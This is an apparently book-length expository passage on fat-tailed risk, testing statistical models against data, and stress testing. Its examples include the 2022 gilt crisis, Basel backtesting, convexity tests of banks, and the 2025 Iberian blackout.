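Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *What caused the LDI crisis?*, separated the effect of the forced sales from that of the government's announcement. They compared gilts that LDI funds held in large amounts with gilts of similar maturity that the funds held in small amounts. At the peak, the heavily held gilts were about 7 per cent cheaper. From this they estimate, in what they call a "back of the envelope calculation", that forced sales caused about half of the total fall in prices.

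### Incentives and leverage as rival explanations

Many people blame these failures more on pay and borrowing than on statistics. For the mortgage securities, there is good evidence that pay played a part. Issuers paid the agencies that rated their products, and banks needed only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still produce a large AAA slice. They were deliberately looking for risks that the rating model missed, much as a trader may look for positions whose losses fall just beyond a value-at-risk limit.

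Incentives help to explain why so few people corrected the model and why banks made so many of the securities, but the scheme depended on the model's errors. With a realistic correlation and default rate, far fewer slices would have qualified for AAA, and the business would have been much smaller. Goldman Sachs had similar reasons to sell these securities but, unlike most of its rivals, modelled them with default rates and correlations inferred from market prices. It began to leave the market in late 2006. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that its different model may partly explain this, although lawsuits prevented them from interviewing the people involved. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch lost tens of billions of dollars on such securities, which would be strange if their senior managers had understood the risk.

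Leverage caused more of the damage at LTCM. At a leverage of 5, a loss of 1.4 per cent of assets would have cost about 7 per cent of capital, and the fund would have survived easily. The Working Group says that the managers had a reason to borrow more because they wanted higher returns and fees, and that no lender checked the total. But the managers also lost most of their own stakes, and they relied on their risk models to decide how much borrowing was safe, so the models' error contributed to the excessive leverage.

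Leverage contributed to the gilt crisis but does not fully explain it. *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (Pinter, 2023) found that firms with larger borrowing and interest-rate exposures sold more gilts. But Pinter and colleagues calculate that the LDI funds' debt was at most 15 to 20 per cent of the combined assets of the funds and the pension schemes behind them. The schemes had enough money to prevent the sales but could not move it in time.

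Suppose a pension scheme has £100 and wants £150 of gilts. If it borrows £50 directly, a 20 per cent fall in gilt prices leaves it with gilts worth £120, far more than the debt. If it instead puts £30 into an LDI fund that borrows £120, the same fall wipes out the fund's capital, while the scheme's other £70 sits in a separate account, perhaps awaiting the trustees' approval to be moved. Funds that served many schemes had the most approvals to collect, and by the end of October they had sold about 11 percentage points more of their gilts than funds with a single client.

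## Testing the model against the data

Tests of British pension funds relied on records from a calm market. An analyst can at least check whether the model behind such a test fits the record. Analysts usually plot the largest losses first, then estimate the tail exponent, alpha, and then compare the power law's fit with that of other distributions. Once the model is in use, they count how often losses exceed its limits. All these checks depend on the few largest losses in the record, so any of them can miss a fat tail.

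### Plots of the largest losses

A *log-log plot* of the losses shows, for each loss size, the share of losses at least that large, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. A power law gives a straight line with a slope of −alpha, while a thin tail bends downwards ever more steeply.

However, a straight line is weak evidence of a power law. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and a thin-tailed exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight. Estimating alpha from the slope is also risky. When they drew 10,000 values from a power law with an alpha of 1.5, straight lines fitted to two kinds of histogram gave estimates of 0.39 and 0.19. (The paper's exponents are one higher because they describe the density, not the chance of exceeding x.) A line fitted to the plot of exceedances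 gave a close estimate, 1.487, but the actual error was about 40 times the stated standard error of 0.0003.

Researchers still rely on such plots. *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (2026) treats a roughly straight plot of insurance losses as a reason to use power-law methods. Taleb concedes that a lognormal might fit the S&P 500 plot if one removed the crash of October 1987, but says that "all one needs is a single event".

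A *mean excess plot* shows, for each threshold K, the average amount by which losses larger than K exceed it. As K rises, this average shrinks under a normal distribution and stays constant under an exponential one. Under a power law with α above 1, it grows as K/(α − 1), so a rising line is a sign of a fat tail. Taleb uses a version that divides the average of all values beyond K by K. This ratio falls towards 1 if the tail is thin and levels off at α/(α − 1) if it follows a power law. He found that the ratio for the S&P 500 did not fall at large K.

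The right-hand end of the plot is unreliable because each point there averages only a few losses. A lognormal also produces a rising line, which is why Corral could use the same plot against the claim of an infinite mean for epidemics. If alpha is 1 or less, the plot still shows finite numbers even though the true average is infinite.

### How much one observation counts

Analysts use a *maximum-to-sum plot* to check whether an average is finite. To test the average fourth power, they raise every value to the fourth power, divide the largest result by the sum of all the results, and repeat this as the record grows. The ratio falls towards zero if the average is finite, but keeps jumping back up with new extremes if it is infinite. For the S&P 500, the ratio had not settled after about 16,000 days, and Taleb concludes that the average fourth power is infinite.

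The last point on this plot is the share of the total due to one day, which was 79 per cent for both the S&P 500 and crude oil. Taleb's other figures include 72 per cent for Japan's Nikkei index, 54 for Britain's FTSE, 27 for the yen and 20 for Germany's DAX.

A low share may only mean that the record missed a crash. The DAX data covered the 18 years up to 2008, so they left out the crash of 1987. The share also changes with the length of the record. *Stylized Facts and Simulating Long Range Financial Data* (2016) measured the *kurtosis* of a longer S&P 500 record. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and is 3 for a normal distribution. Removing the largest move cut it from 21.5 to 15.4, a fall of more than a quarter. Adding a new extreme can have a far larger effect. Taleb reports that the kurtosis of changes in weekly US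 jobless claims rose from 8 to more than 550 after a single observation in April 2020.

If alpha is 3, the largest observation will account for about 40 per cent of the sum of the fourth powers on average, however long the record. This share varies widely from one record to another, so it is a poor guide to alpha. *Heavy Tailed Distributions in Finance* (2015) argues that high kurtosis in a sample does not prove that the true kurtosis is infinite. One of its examples has a finite kurtosis of 303 and produces deviations of more than ten standard deviations about once in 1,000 draws. Whether the true kurtosis is finite matters less to a risk manager than to a theorist, because a standard deviation estimated from such data is unreliable either way.

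### Estimating alpha

The best-known estimate of alpha is the *Hill estimate*. The analyst divides each of the k largest values by the (k + 1)th largest, takes the logarithms of these ratios and averages them. The estimate of alpha is 1 divided by that average. For an exact power law the standard error is about alpha/√k, so 100 extreme values from a tail with an alpha of 3 give a standard error of about 0.3.

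Choosing k is difficult. Suppose losses follow the Student t distribution with an alpha of 3, which looks like a power law only far from the centre. The largest 5 per cent of losses then give an estimate of about 2.45, however long the record. The largest 1 per cent give 2.8, but in 1,000 days that is only ten losses, and the standard error is about 0.9. Analysts often plot the estimate against k and pick a stretch where it looks stable, but two analysts may well pick different ones.

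Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025), in *Adaptive tail index estimation*, propose replacing this judgement with a rule that chooses k from the data without assuming how quickly the distribution settles into a power law. They aim for a k that is "good enough" rather than the best one. Their guarantees still leave a lot of uncertainty when the sample is small. If k is small enough that bias stays below the chance error, their formula gives 95 per cent confidence that the estimate of 1/alpha is within 77 per cent of the true value for 100 extremes, and within 20 per cent for 1,000. The typical error is much smaller, about 10 per cent for 100 extremes.

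*Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026) corrects the estimate of the tail index for bias and tests the correction on simulated samples of 500 values. On records of web use from 1994, the corrected estimate fitted the largest values more closely than a Hill estimate read off the stable stretch of the Hill plot. Both methods assume that the tail is a power law.

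Fitting the *excesses*, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold, does not require that assumption. Extreme value theory shows that, for a very wide class of distributions, the chance of an excess larger than y approaches (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ) as the threshold rises, where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a power law with an alpha of 1/ξ, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means losses have an upper limit.

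This flexibility makes the estimate of ξ less precise. With k excesses, its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k, which matches the 0.52 that Cirillo and Taleb reported for their 25 or so large epidemics. If the true alpha is 3 (ξ = 0.33), 50 excesses give a 95 per cent range for ξ of roughly −0.04 to 0.70, which includes both thin tails and tails with infinite variance.

### Is it a power law at all?

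The Hill formula gives an alpha for any set of positive numbers, whether or not they follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues therefore combine estimation with two tests.

1. For each possible threshold, estimate alpha from the values above it and measure the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. Keep the threshold with the smallest gap.
2. Simulate about 2,500 data sets from the fitted model and fit each one in the same way. Reject the power law if 10 per cent or fewer of them have a larger gap than the real data.
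3. Compare the power law with rivals such as the lognormal by calculating how probable each makes the data, and check whether chance could explain the difference.

They applied this procedure to 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen passed the second step, and the seven that failed included those for wildfires and Californian earthquakes. Among those that passed, a list of 115 wars gave an alpha of 0.7, close to Cirillo and Taleb's 0.63 for a different list, and a list of 211 American blackouts gave 1.3.

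A pass means only that the data do not contradict a power law. Samples of about 100 values drawn from a lognormal or exponential distribution usually passed too. Clauset and colleagues could rule out the lognormal for just one of the 24 real data sets, the sizes of web downloads, and the power law did not fit that one either. They found the power law truly convincing only for the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. For the blackouts, they could not firmly rule out even the exponential.

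The lognormal from their 100-value experiment shows why it is so hard to choose between a lognormal and a power law. The table compares the two above the lognormal's threshold of 15. The power law has an alpha of 1.09, which gives it the same chance as the lognormal of producing a value at least ten times the threshold.

| Multiple of the threshold | Chance of exceeding it, lognormal | Chance of exceeding it, power law |
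|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 30% |
| 10 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 0.20% | 0.66% |
| 1,000 | 0.0014% | 0.053% |

Among 100 values above the threshold, the analyst should expect 35 to be more than three times the threshold under the lognormal and 30 under the power law, a difference that chance could easily produce. The curves differ much more for extreme values. The power law makes a value above 1,000 times the threshold 38 times as likely as the lognormal does, and its mean is 11.9 times the threshold, compared with 4.6 for the lognormal. Someone who has to set a reserve from 100 such losses would do better to calculate it under both curves than to choose one.

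Another option is to avoid choosing a curve. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) looks for upper limits on the chance of a large loss without assuming a particular model. Its example is the Dow Jones index from 2015 to 2022, which had a daily standard deviation of 1.187 per cent. A one-day fall of 15 per cent is 12.7 standard deviations below the mean, which a normal distribution makes practically impossible. Cantelli's inequality, a classical limit, puts the chance of a fall of k standard deviations at no more than 1/(1 + k²), which here is 1 in 161. This holds for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation, but it is loose enough to permit such a crash more than once a year.

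Most of these methods also assume that observations are independent, but large market moves cluster. When Taleb shuffled the S&P 500's daily returns into random order, kurtosis fell over longer measurement periods, as it would with thin tails. It did not fall when the returns were in their original order, so clustering accounts for part of the fatness of the tails. The largest losses may be closer to independent. In about 17,000 days, Taleb counted 9 record one-day losses and 16 record one-day gains, compared with the 10.3 of each expected if returns were independent.

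### Counting breaches

A bank can test a model in use by comparing each day's loss with the value at risk, which is called *backtesting*. A loss beyond this limit is a *breach*. A correct 99 per cent limit produces an average of 2.5 breaches in a year of 250 trading days. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, sorts the results into three zones. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the figures below for breach rates of 1, 2 and 5 per cent. The 1.37 per cent row shows a bank that sets its limit from a normal model when its losses follow the Student t distribution.

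| True chance of a breach each day | Green zone (0–4 breaches) | Amber zone (5–9) | Red zone (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 1.37% (normal model, Student t losses) | 73.8% | 25.9% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off separates accurate models from inaccurate ones well. A cut-off of five breaches would reject 10.8 per cent of accurate models and still accept 43.9 per cent of models that breach twice as often as they should. A bank in the green zone multiplies its modelled risk by 1.50 to find the capital it needs. The multiplier rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone and reaches 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model.

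A supervisor who counts breaches will probably not notice that the bank is using the wrong curve. The bank's normal model sets the 99 per cent limit at 2.33 standard deviations, which Student t losses exceed on 3.4 days a year instead of the expected 2.5. The supervisor would need about 20 years of data to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Yet the average breach exceeds the limit by 1.29 standard deviations, nearly four times the 0.34 that the normal model predicts. Testing at a lower limit doesn't help, because at 97.5 per cent the Student t losses cause breaches on only 2.1 per cent of days instead of the expected 2.5 per cent, which makes the faulty model look too cautious.

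The multiplier needed also depends on the assumed distribution. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the limit covers 98 per cent of days. Restoring 99 per cent coverage would mean raising the limit by 13 per cent under a normal distribution, but by 30 per cent under the Student t. The Committee says that concern about fat tails influenced its multipliers, but the first step, from 1.50 to 1.70, is only the 13 per cent increase needed under a normal distribution.

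Tests of expected shortfall use the size of breaches as well as their number. Even a crude check on size does better than a count. If a supervisor rejects the normal model after any loss of more than four standard deviations, the chance of rejecting it within a year is 0.8 per cent when the model is correct and 54 per cent when losses follow the Student t. If the supervisor instead rejects it after five breaches, the chances are 11 and 26 per cent. Formal tests compare the average size of the breaches with the size the model predicts, but with only two or three breaches a year the average is erratic, and a once-in-20-years loss will usually be missing from the data.

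As of August 2026, the Basel rules base capital on expected shortfall but still require banks to backtest value at risk. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires this test at the 99 per cent confidence level for the whole bank and at both 97.5 and 99 per cent for each trading desk. A desk with more than 30 breaches at 97.5 per cent or more than 12 at 99 per cent in a year must calculate its capital by a standard formula instead of its own model. Banks may also run other tests.

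Under a separate requirement, banks compare each desk's daily profits and losses according to the risk model with those from the bank's pricing system. A desk is in the green zone if the two series have a rank correlation above 0.80 and their cumulative distributions differ by less than 0.09 at every point. This comparison can reveal a risk that the risk model leaves out if the pricing system includes it.

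### How one event can refute a model

A single loss can sometimes distinguish between models when years of counting cannot. Suppose an analyst is 99 per cent sure that losses are normal and gives a 1 per cent chance to the Student t distribution with the same standard deviation. The next loss is more than four standard deviations, which is 97 times as likely under the Student t as under the normal. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 99 by 97 raises the probability of the Student t to about 50 per cent. A loss of more than five standard deviations would instead raise it to 98 per cent.

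This reasoning applies to the next draw, not to the worst day in a long record. Over 1,000 days, the Student t model predicts about three losses beyond four standard deviations. If only one occurs, that count is 4.6 times as likely under the Student t as under the normal. Leaving aside what the other 999 days show, this raises the probability of the fat-tailed model only from 1 to about 4 per cent. Taleb's rule of thumb is to reject the normal distribution after any event beyond four or five standard deviations. Five is the safer threshold for a long record, because 17,000 days drawn from a normal distribution have a 66 per cent chance of including at least one deviation beyond four in either direction, but only a 1 per cent chance of including one beyond five.

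In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained a 27 per cent fall in the value of one of the bank's hedge funds since January by citing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated that under a normal distribution one such daily loss should occur about once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, far less often than the once in 100,000 years that commentators had suggested. Such a loss is about as likely as winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. They concluded that the banks reporting such losses were either incredibly unlucky or incompetent.

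A fat tail can move the decimal point in the probability of an extreme loss by much more than a hundred places. Under the Student t distribution with an alpha of 3, a loss of 25 standard deviations has a chance of about 1 in 74,000, or once in 300 years of trading. Dowd and colleagues dismiss fat tails as irrelevant in a footnote, but they consider a shift of only a hundred places, which would still leave such a loss practically impossible.

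If days were independent, two consecutive losses of 25 standard deviations would occur only once in 22 million years, even under the Student t distribution. Giving Goldman's model a fatter tail is therefore not enough to explain several such losses in a row. More probably, one large move made another more likely, or the bank had estimated its standard deviation from a calmer period. If that estimate was five times too small, the losses were really five standard deviations.

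### Dragon kings

In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, the physicist Didier Sornette (2009) argues that some extreme events are too large even for the fat-tailed power law that fits the smaller ones. He calls them *dragon kings* and attributes them to special mechanisms, such as feedback that drives a system towards a tipping point. He believes that people can sometimes predict these events because the mechanism builds up beforehand. His examples include stock market crashes, earthquakes, epileptic seizures and the sizes of cities.

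*Prediction* (2010) presents the idea as a refutation of the black swan. The paper treats black swans as random draws from the same power law as smaller events, with no warning signs. But Taleb's definition depends on what an observer's model leaves out, so a crash that Sornette foresaw could still be a black swan for everyone else.

*Critical Market Crashes* treats the crash of 1987 as a run of four daily falls in the Dow Jones index, of 3.8, 2.4, 4.6 and 22.6 per cent, for a total loss of 30.7 per cent. Nine of the index's 14 largest runs of losses in the twentieth century lasted at least four days, which suggests that falls on successive days become linked in a crisis. The paper fits an exponential distribution to daily losses. This distribution has a thin tail and gives a fall of 22.6 per cent a chance of about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁵, which makes the last day of the crash an outlier. That day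 is not an outlier under a fat-tailed distribution such as a Student t with an alpha of 3 and a daily standard deviation of 1.2 per cent, where a fall of that size comes about once in 125 years.

Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, found the same problem in other data. They fitted a curve to the large values, leaving out the very largest, then checked whether those fell outside the range expected by chance. They studied American catastrophe losses from 1990 to 2004, the largest of which came from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attacks of September 11. Two of the three looked like outliers from a Pareto curve fitted to all the losses, but none did when they fitted only the tail. They then examined 1,543 runs of losses on the NASDAQ stock index. Nearly all of the largest tenth deviated from a curve fitted to all the runs, but not even the most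 extreme deviated from a curve fitted to the tail. They conclude that dragon kings are "a model dependent feature".

In *Dragon-kings* (2012), Sornette and Ouillon see clear evidence of dragon-kings in many systems but call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce. Sornette is more confident about finance in *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), where he says his group warned of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. These two successes are hard to judge without a list of all the group's warnings, including those not followed by a crash. The evidence for feedback is stronger, since forced sales caused an estimated half of the fall in British gilts in 2022. But the borrowing and crowded positions behind such sales can persist for years before anything sets off the selling.

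## Testing how the system responds to larger shocks

Analysts can look for dangerous borrowing before a crisis by testing the system itself instead of relying on its past record. The usual method is a *stress test*, which calculates the effects of a specified severe shock. Stress tests can be falsely reassuring. Taleb and colleagues cite Iceland as the most notable example, where the financial system went through stress tests just before its liquidity crisis.

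### Three tests instead of one

In their International Monetary Fund paper, Taleb and colleagues propose running the test three times, because a single run does not show how fast the harm is growing. Let f(x) be the result of a shock of size x, such as a bank's remaining capital. The analyst chooses a step, d, and calculates the result for the original shock, a larger one and a smaller one:

H = (f(x + d) + f(x − d))/2 − f(x)

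If harm is proportional to the shock, H is zero, because the smaller shock reduces harm by as much as the larger one increases it. If harm accelerates as the shock grows, H is negative when f measures something good, such as capital, and positive when f measures something bad, such as debt. In the earlier example of a deficit that depends on unemployment, H is 112.5 billion, the amount by which the forecast was too low.

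The test relies on the theorem that links fragility to how the response curves, and on the idea that a faulty ruler can still show whether a child is growing. H compares results from the same model, so some of the model's errors cancel out. If the model understates every loss by the same amount, or by an amount proportional to the shock, H is still correct. If it understates every loss by a third, H is a third too small but has the correct sign. An error that curves with the shock can make H wrong. Taleb and colleagues therefore require, among other conditions, that the model's bias does not change sign.

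Losses in finance often grow faster than the size of the shock because large sales push prices down. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that a trader had built up a position of about $70 billion in share index futures. It sold the position in three days and lost €6.4 billion. Taleb and colleagues argue that ten sales of $7 billion, spread over weeks or months, would have cost far less.

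### Twelve American banks

Taleb and colleagues applied the test to 12 large, unnamed US banks. Their central scenario had almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016, leaving output 10 percentage points below the forecast. They put the likelihood of a slump this deep at about 4 per cent, based on the record of advanced economies since 1980. They also assumed a 20 per cent fall in house prices, heavy trading losses, and borrowing costs that rose as a bank's capital fell.

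The result, f, was each bank's *Tier 1 ratio*, its core capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. Taleb and colleagues then made the scenario worse and better by one and two *mean deviations* (a mean deviation is a variable's average distance from its mean). They changed economic growth, credit growth, credit losses and income separately, then changed the last three together. The table shows four of the banks, with H calculated for steps of two mean deviations. Rank 1 is the worst of the 12.

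| Bank | Change in Tier 1 ratio in the central scenario (points) | Rank by loss | H for economic growth | Rank | H for three drivers together | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 2 | −13.65 | 3 | −0.45 | 2 | −12.33 | 1 |
| Bank 3 | −8.48 | 7 | −0.86 | 1 | −6.64 | 2 |
| Bank 4 | −2.82 | 9 | −0.23 | 4 | −3.36 | 4 |
| Bank 6 | −15.07 | 2 | −0.03 | 8 | −0.69 | 10 |

Banks 3 and 4 lose capital faster and faster as conditions worsen, although an ordinary stress test would make them look fairly safe. Bank 6 loses a great deal in the central scenario, but its losses hardly accelerate beyond it. H cannot replace the ordinary result, because a supervisor who looked only at H would overlook Bank 6, even though a loss of 15 points would probably ruin it.

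Bank 2's results show why it matters to change several drivers at once. Worsening credit growth, credit losses and income one at a time, by two mean deviations each, lowers its capital ratio by 3.63, 5.16 and 10.72 points, or 19.5 in total. Worsening all three together lowers it by 33.65 points, while improving all three raises it by only 9.00, so H is about −12.3. These losses should not be read literally, because if Bank 2 started near Bank 1's ratio of about 11 per cent, the central scenario alone would have wiped out its capital.

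The choice of step also affects the ranking. When the curvature is constant, doubling the step quadruples H, as happens to Bank 1 when economic growth changes. For Bank 4, H grows twelvefold, from −0.019 to −0.23, so most of the acceleration lies beyond the smaller step. With that step, Bank 4 would have ranked seventh instead of fourth. Taleb and colleagues suggest repeating the test with other steps and scenarios, but concede that there is no obvious point to stop.

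A few banks had a slightly positive H for economic growth, because a bank whose assets shrink in a slump needs less capital to support them. A large H can come from a real danger or a flaw in the model, so the analyst still has to find out what causes the curvature.

The study ranks banks by fragility but does not compare the ranking with later failures, and outsiders cannot do so without the banks' names. To test H properly, researchers would need to calculate it for named banks before a crisis, then check whether it was better than the ordinary stress test at predicting which of them got into trouble. Without that evidence, a high rank by H justifies examining a bank more closely but does not justify predicting that it will fail.

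Taleb and colleagues also tested the public debt of seven countries, with growth 2 percentage points a year below forecast. H was positive for all seven, which here means fragile. Country G had only the fifth-largest increase in debt in the central scenario, 23.7 per cent of GDP, but the highest H. Its debt rose by a further 80.1 points when growth was two mean deviations worse and fell by 63.1 when growth was two mean deviations better. H is half the difference, or 8.5. The model assumed that neither interest rates nor government policies would respond. Rising interest rates would probably increase the acceleration, and spending cuts or tax rises might reduce it.

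### An airport close to capacity

The same test can detect an over-optimised system. In Taleb and Douady's example of an airport, the analyst raises traffic by 10 per cent, lowers it by 10 per cent and compares the effects on travel time. If the increase adds much more time than the decrease saves, the airport is over-optimised.

Suppose planes need an average of two minutes each on a runway. The queueing model used earlier for the clinic gives these results.

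| Planned use of the runway | Average time at planned traffic | With 10% less traffic | With 10% more traffic | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 0.1 minutes |
| 80% | 10 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 16.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 90% | 20 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 200 minutes | 85 minutes |

Raising the planned use from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the average time but multiplies H by about 45. A manager who watched only cost per landing and average delay would see a cheaper airport with somewhat longer queues. The 200 minutes is a long-run average, and a busy afternoon would usually end before the queue grew that long.

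### Starting from the failure

In a *reverse stress test*, the analyst starts with a failure, such as a bank running out of capital, and works back to the shocks that could cause it. The analyst doesn't have to decide in advance which shocks are plausible. That decision was the weak point in the tests of British pension funds before 2022.

In the earlier example, a 20 per cent fall in the price of government bonds wiped out the capital of a fund that had borrowed to buy them. If the bonds lose about 20 per cent when long-term rates rise by one percentage point, a rise of that size would wipe out the fund's capital. Rates would rise that much in four days if each day were as bad as the worst one between 2000 and the crisis. The analyst then lists what could cause four such days in a row, which might include a badly received budget, a fall in foreign bond markets and sales by other funds in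 the same position.

A reverse test does not give the probability of a failure. Many combinations of shocks can lead to the same failure, and the analyst can only find causes that the model contains or that someone thinks of.

The two kinds of test fit into one procedure, shown here for the runway planned at 90 per cent.

1. List everything the measure holds constant. The cost per landing assumes 27 planes an hour, two minutes per plane and an open runway.
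2. Change each item by equal amounts in both directions and calculate H. If traffic rises by 5 per cent, the average time goes from 20 to 36 minutes. If each plane takes 5 per cent longer, it goes to 38 minutes. In both cases H is between 5 and 6 minutes.
3. Double the worst case on record. If the longest closure so far lasted an hour, it left 27 planes waiting and took nine hours to clear, because the runway can handle only three extra planes an hour. A two-hour closure would take 18 hours to clear.
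4. Change several items together, especially those with a common cause. If traffic and the time per plane both rise by 5 per cent, the average time reaches four and a half hours. Taken separately, the two changes add only 35 minutes in total.
5. Start from the failure. The queue grows without limit once traffic multiplied by the time per plane is 11 per cent above the plan. Look for events that could cause this, such as a storm that slows landings and diverts planes from other airports.

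Doubling the worst case is a rule of thumb. It matches the average size of the next record-breaking event in a power-law tail with an alpha of 2, but it is not enough if alpha is lower.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025 nearly 60 million people lost power when the grid failed across all of mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary of the final report by the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years. It was also the first in Europe in which rising voltage brought down the grid. Portugal needed about 12 hours to restore supply and Spain about 16.

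Grid operators normally plan by the *N-1 criterion*, which requires the system to survive the loss of any one line, transformer or power plant. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the operators' calculations on the morning of Spain's April 2025 blackout showed that the system met this standard. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish operator's own account, attributes the collapse to a combination of factors that went beyond the N-1 criterion.

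A grid's voltage depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage, and long, lightly loaded lines add to the surplus. Power plants can absorb it, as can *shunt reactors*, which are coils that operators connect to the grid. Spain's large conventional plants had to adjust how much they absorbed as the voltage changed. Most of its wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less whenever output fell, even if the voltage was rising.

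Shortly after noon, power flows across the grid began to oscillate. Operators followed their standard plan of connecting more lines and cutting exports, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the oscillations had temporarily lowered the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, and *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) describe the final minute and a half.

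| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), which also reduces their absorption of reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking with it 355 MW of generation and more absorption |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:17 | Plants producing 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz, followed by 928 MW across five provinces |
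| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Each plant that disconnected because of high voltage stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher at other plants. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use, but operators had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time. The grid also cut off customers automatically. Cutting off customers helps when demand exceeds supply, as in Texas in 2021, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

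Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts (kV) on its 400 kV lines, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, while generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. This left little room for error. Yet when the Granada transformer disconnected, its 400 kV side was at only 417.9 kV, well within the Spanish limit. The protective relay that disconnected it measured the voltage on the other side, which was higher relative to its normal level.

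Under the official scale for grid incidents, the overvoltage in Spain did not count as a violation. The voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds, and the scale counts only periods longer than 30 seconds, according to part of the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026).

### Could a stress test have found it?

Testing larger shocks in the planners' usual model would probably not have revealed the danger. An N-1 check removes one element and calculates the steady-state voltages, after the grid has settled. It includes the transmission lines but not the relays inside power plants, so one disconnection cannot trigger another. Albustami and Taha report that even the investigators' own steady-state models reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of the 16 to 17 kV rise at Granada. Such a model would have given a small H because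 it left out the process that made the harm accelerate.

Albustami and Taha built a model that includes the relays, using an artificial grid with 2,000 connection points, not a copy of the Iberian one. When renewable plants reduced their output by 708 MW over 48 seconds, the first plant disconnected after 15 seconds and 14 more followed within two seconds. The affected region broke away from the rest of the grid four seconds after the first disconnection. Nothing disconnected without the cut in output, and none of these plants disconnected if they adjusted their absorption to the voltage.

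They then screened 74 possible events in less than four minutes with a faster approximate method. It flagged the cut in output and 45 of the other 73 events, including all 33 that proved dangerous in full simulations. An operator who saw so many warnings would know that the grid was fragile, but not which event would bring it down.

Albustami and Taha's simulations are good evidence that a suitable model can show the danger of collapse, but weaker evidence that someone would have built one before the blackout in Spain. The artificial grid never collapsed in 57 simulations of its original condition. It collapsed only after they changed its plants, loads, connections and controls to resemble those of Spain's grid, and they knew what to change because the blackout had already happened.

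Red Eléctrica (2025) states that its calculations assumed all generators met the technical rules. The investigators found that some conventional plants did not provide the required voltage support. Without building a new model, planners could have repeated the calculations with several plants providing less support than required. This would probably have shown a smaller margin, though not the chain of disconnections.

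There had been warnings before the blackout. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute, describes repeated breaches of voltage limits in Spain and frequent disconnections caused by high voltage. The number of plants scheduled to control voltage on the day of the blackout was the lowest recorded in 2025. But Red Eléctrica says there were no signs at noon that could have even remotely predicted the blackout. Both accounts come from interested parties, since Red Eléctrica ran the grid and the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British researchers, is closer to EPRI's view. It describes the conditions as challenging but says they should not have been unexpected or unmanageable.

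Albustami and Taha conclude that the exact sequence would have been hard to predict, but that the weaknesses behind it were visible beforehand. Finding these weaknesses by calculation requires data that operators often lack. In tests on four other model grids, they found that operators who could measure voltage only on the transmission side had too little information to judge 98 per cent of the plants.

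## Protecting against what the model leaves out, and what it costs

A planner who cannot find every weakness in a system can still choose a design that works tolerably well when the model is somewhat wrong. Such a design is usually less efficient in ordinary conditions, just as the risk-averse forester gave up a little yield and a buffer sits idle on most days. How much efficiency the planner gives up depends on which errors the design is meant to withstand.

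### Making the worst case as good as possible

*Robust optimisation* replaces the best estimate with a set of possibilities and picks the design whose worst result within that set is best. Suppose a gas company reserves pipeline capacity for 100 factories, each of which uses between 5 and 15 units a day, and 10 on average. If the set includes every combination of demands, the company must reserve 1,500 units a day, 50% more than average demand.

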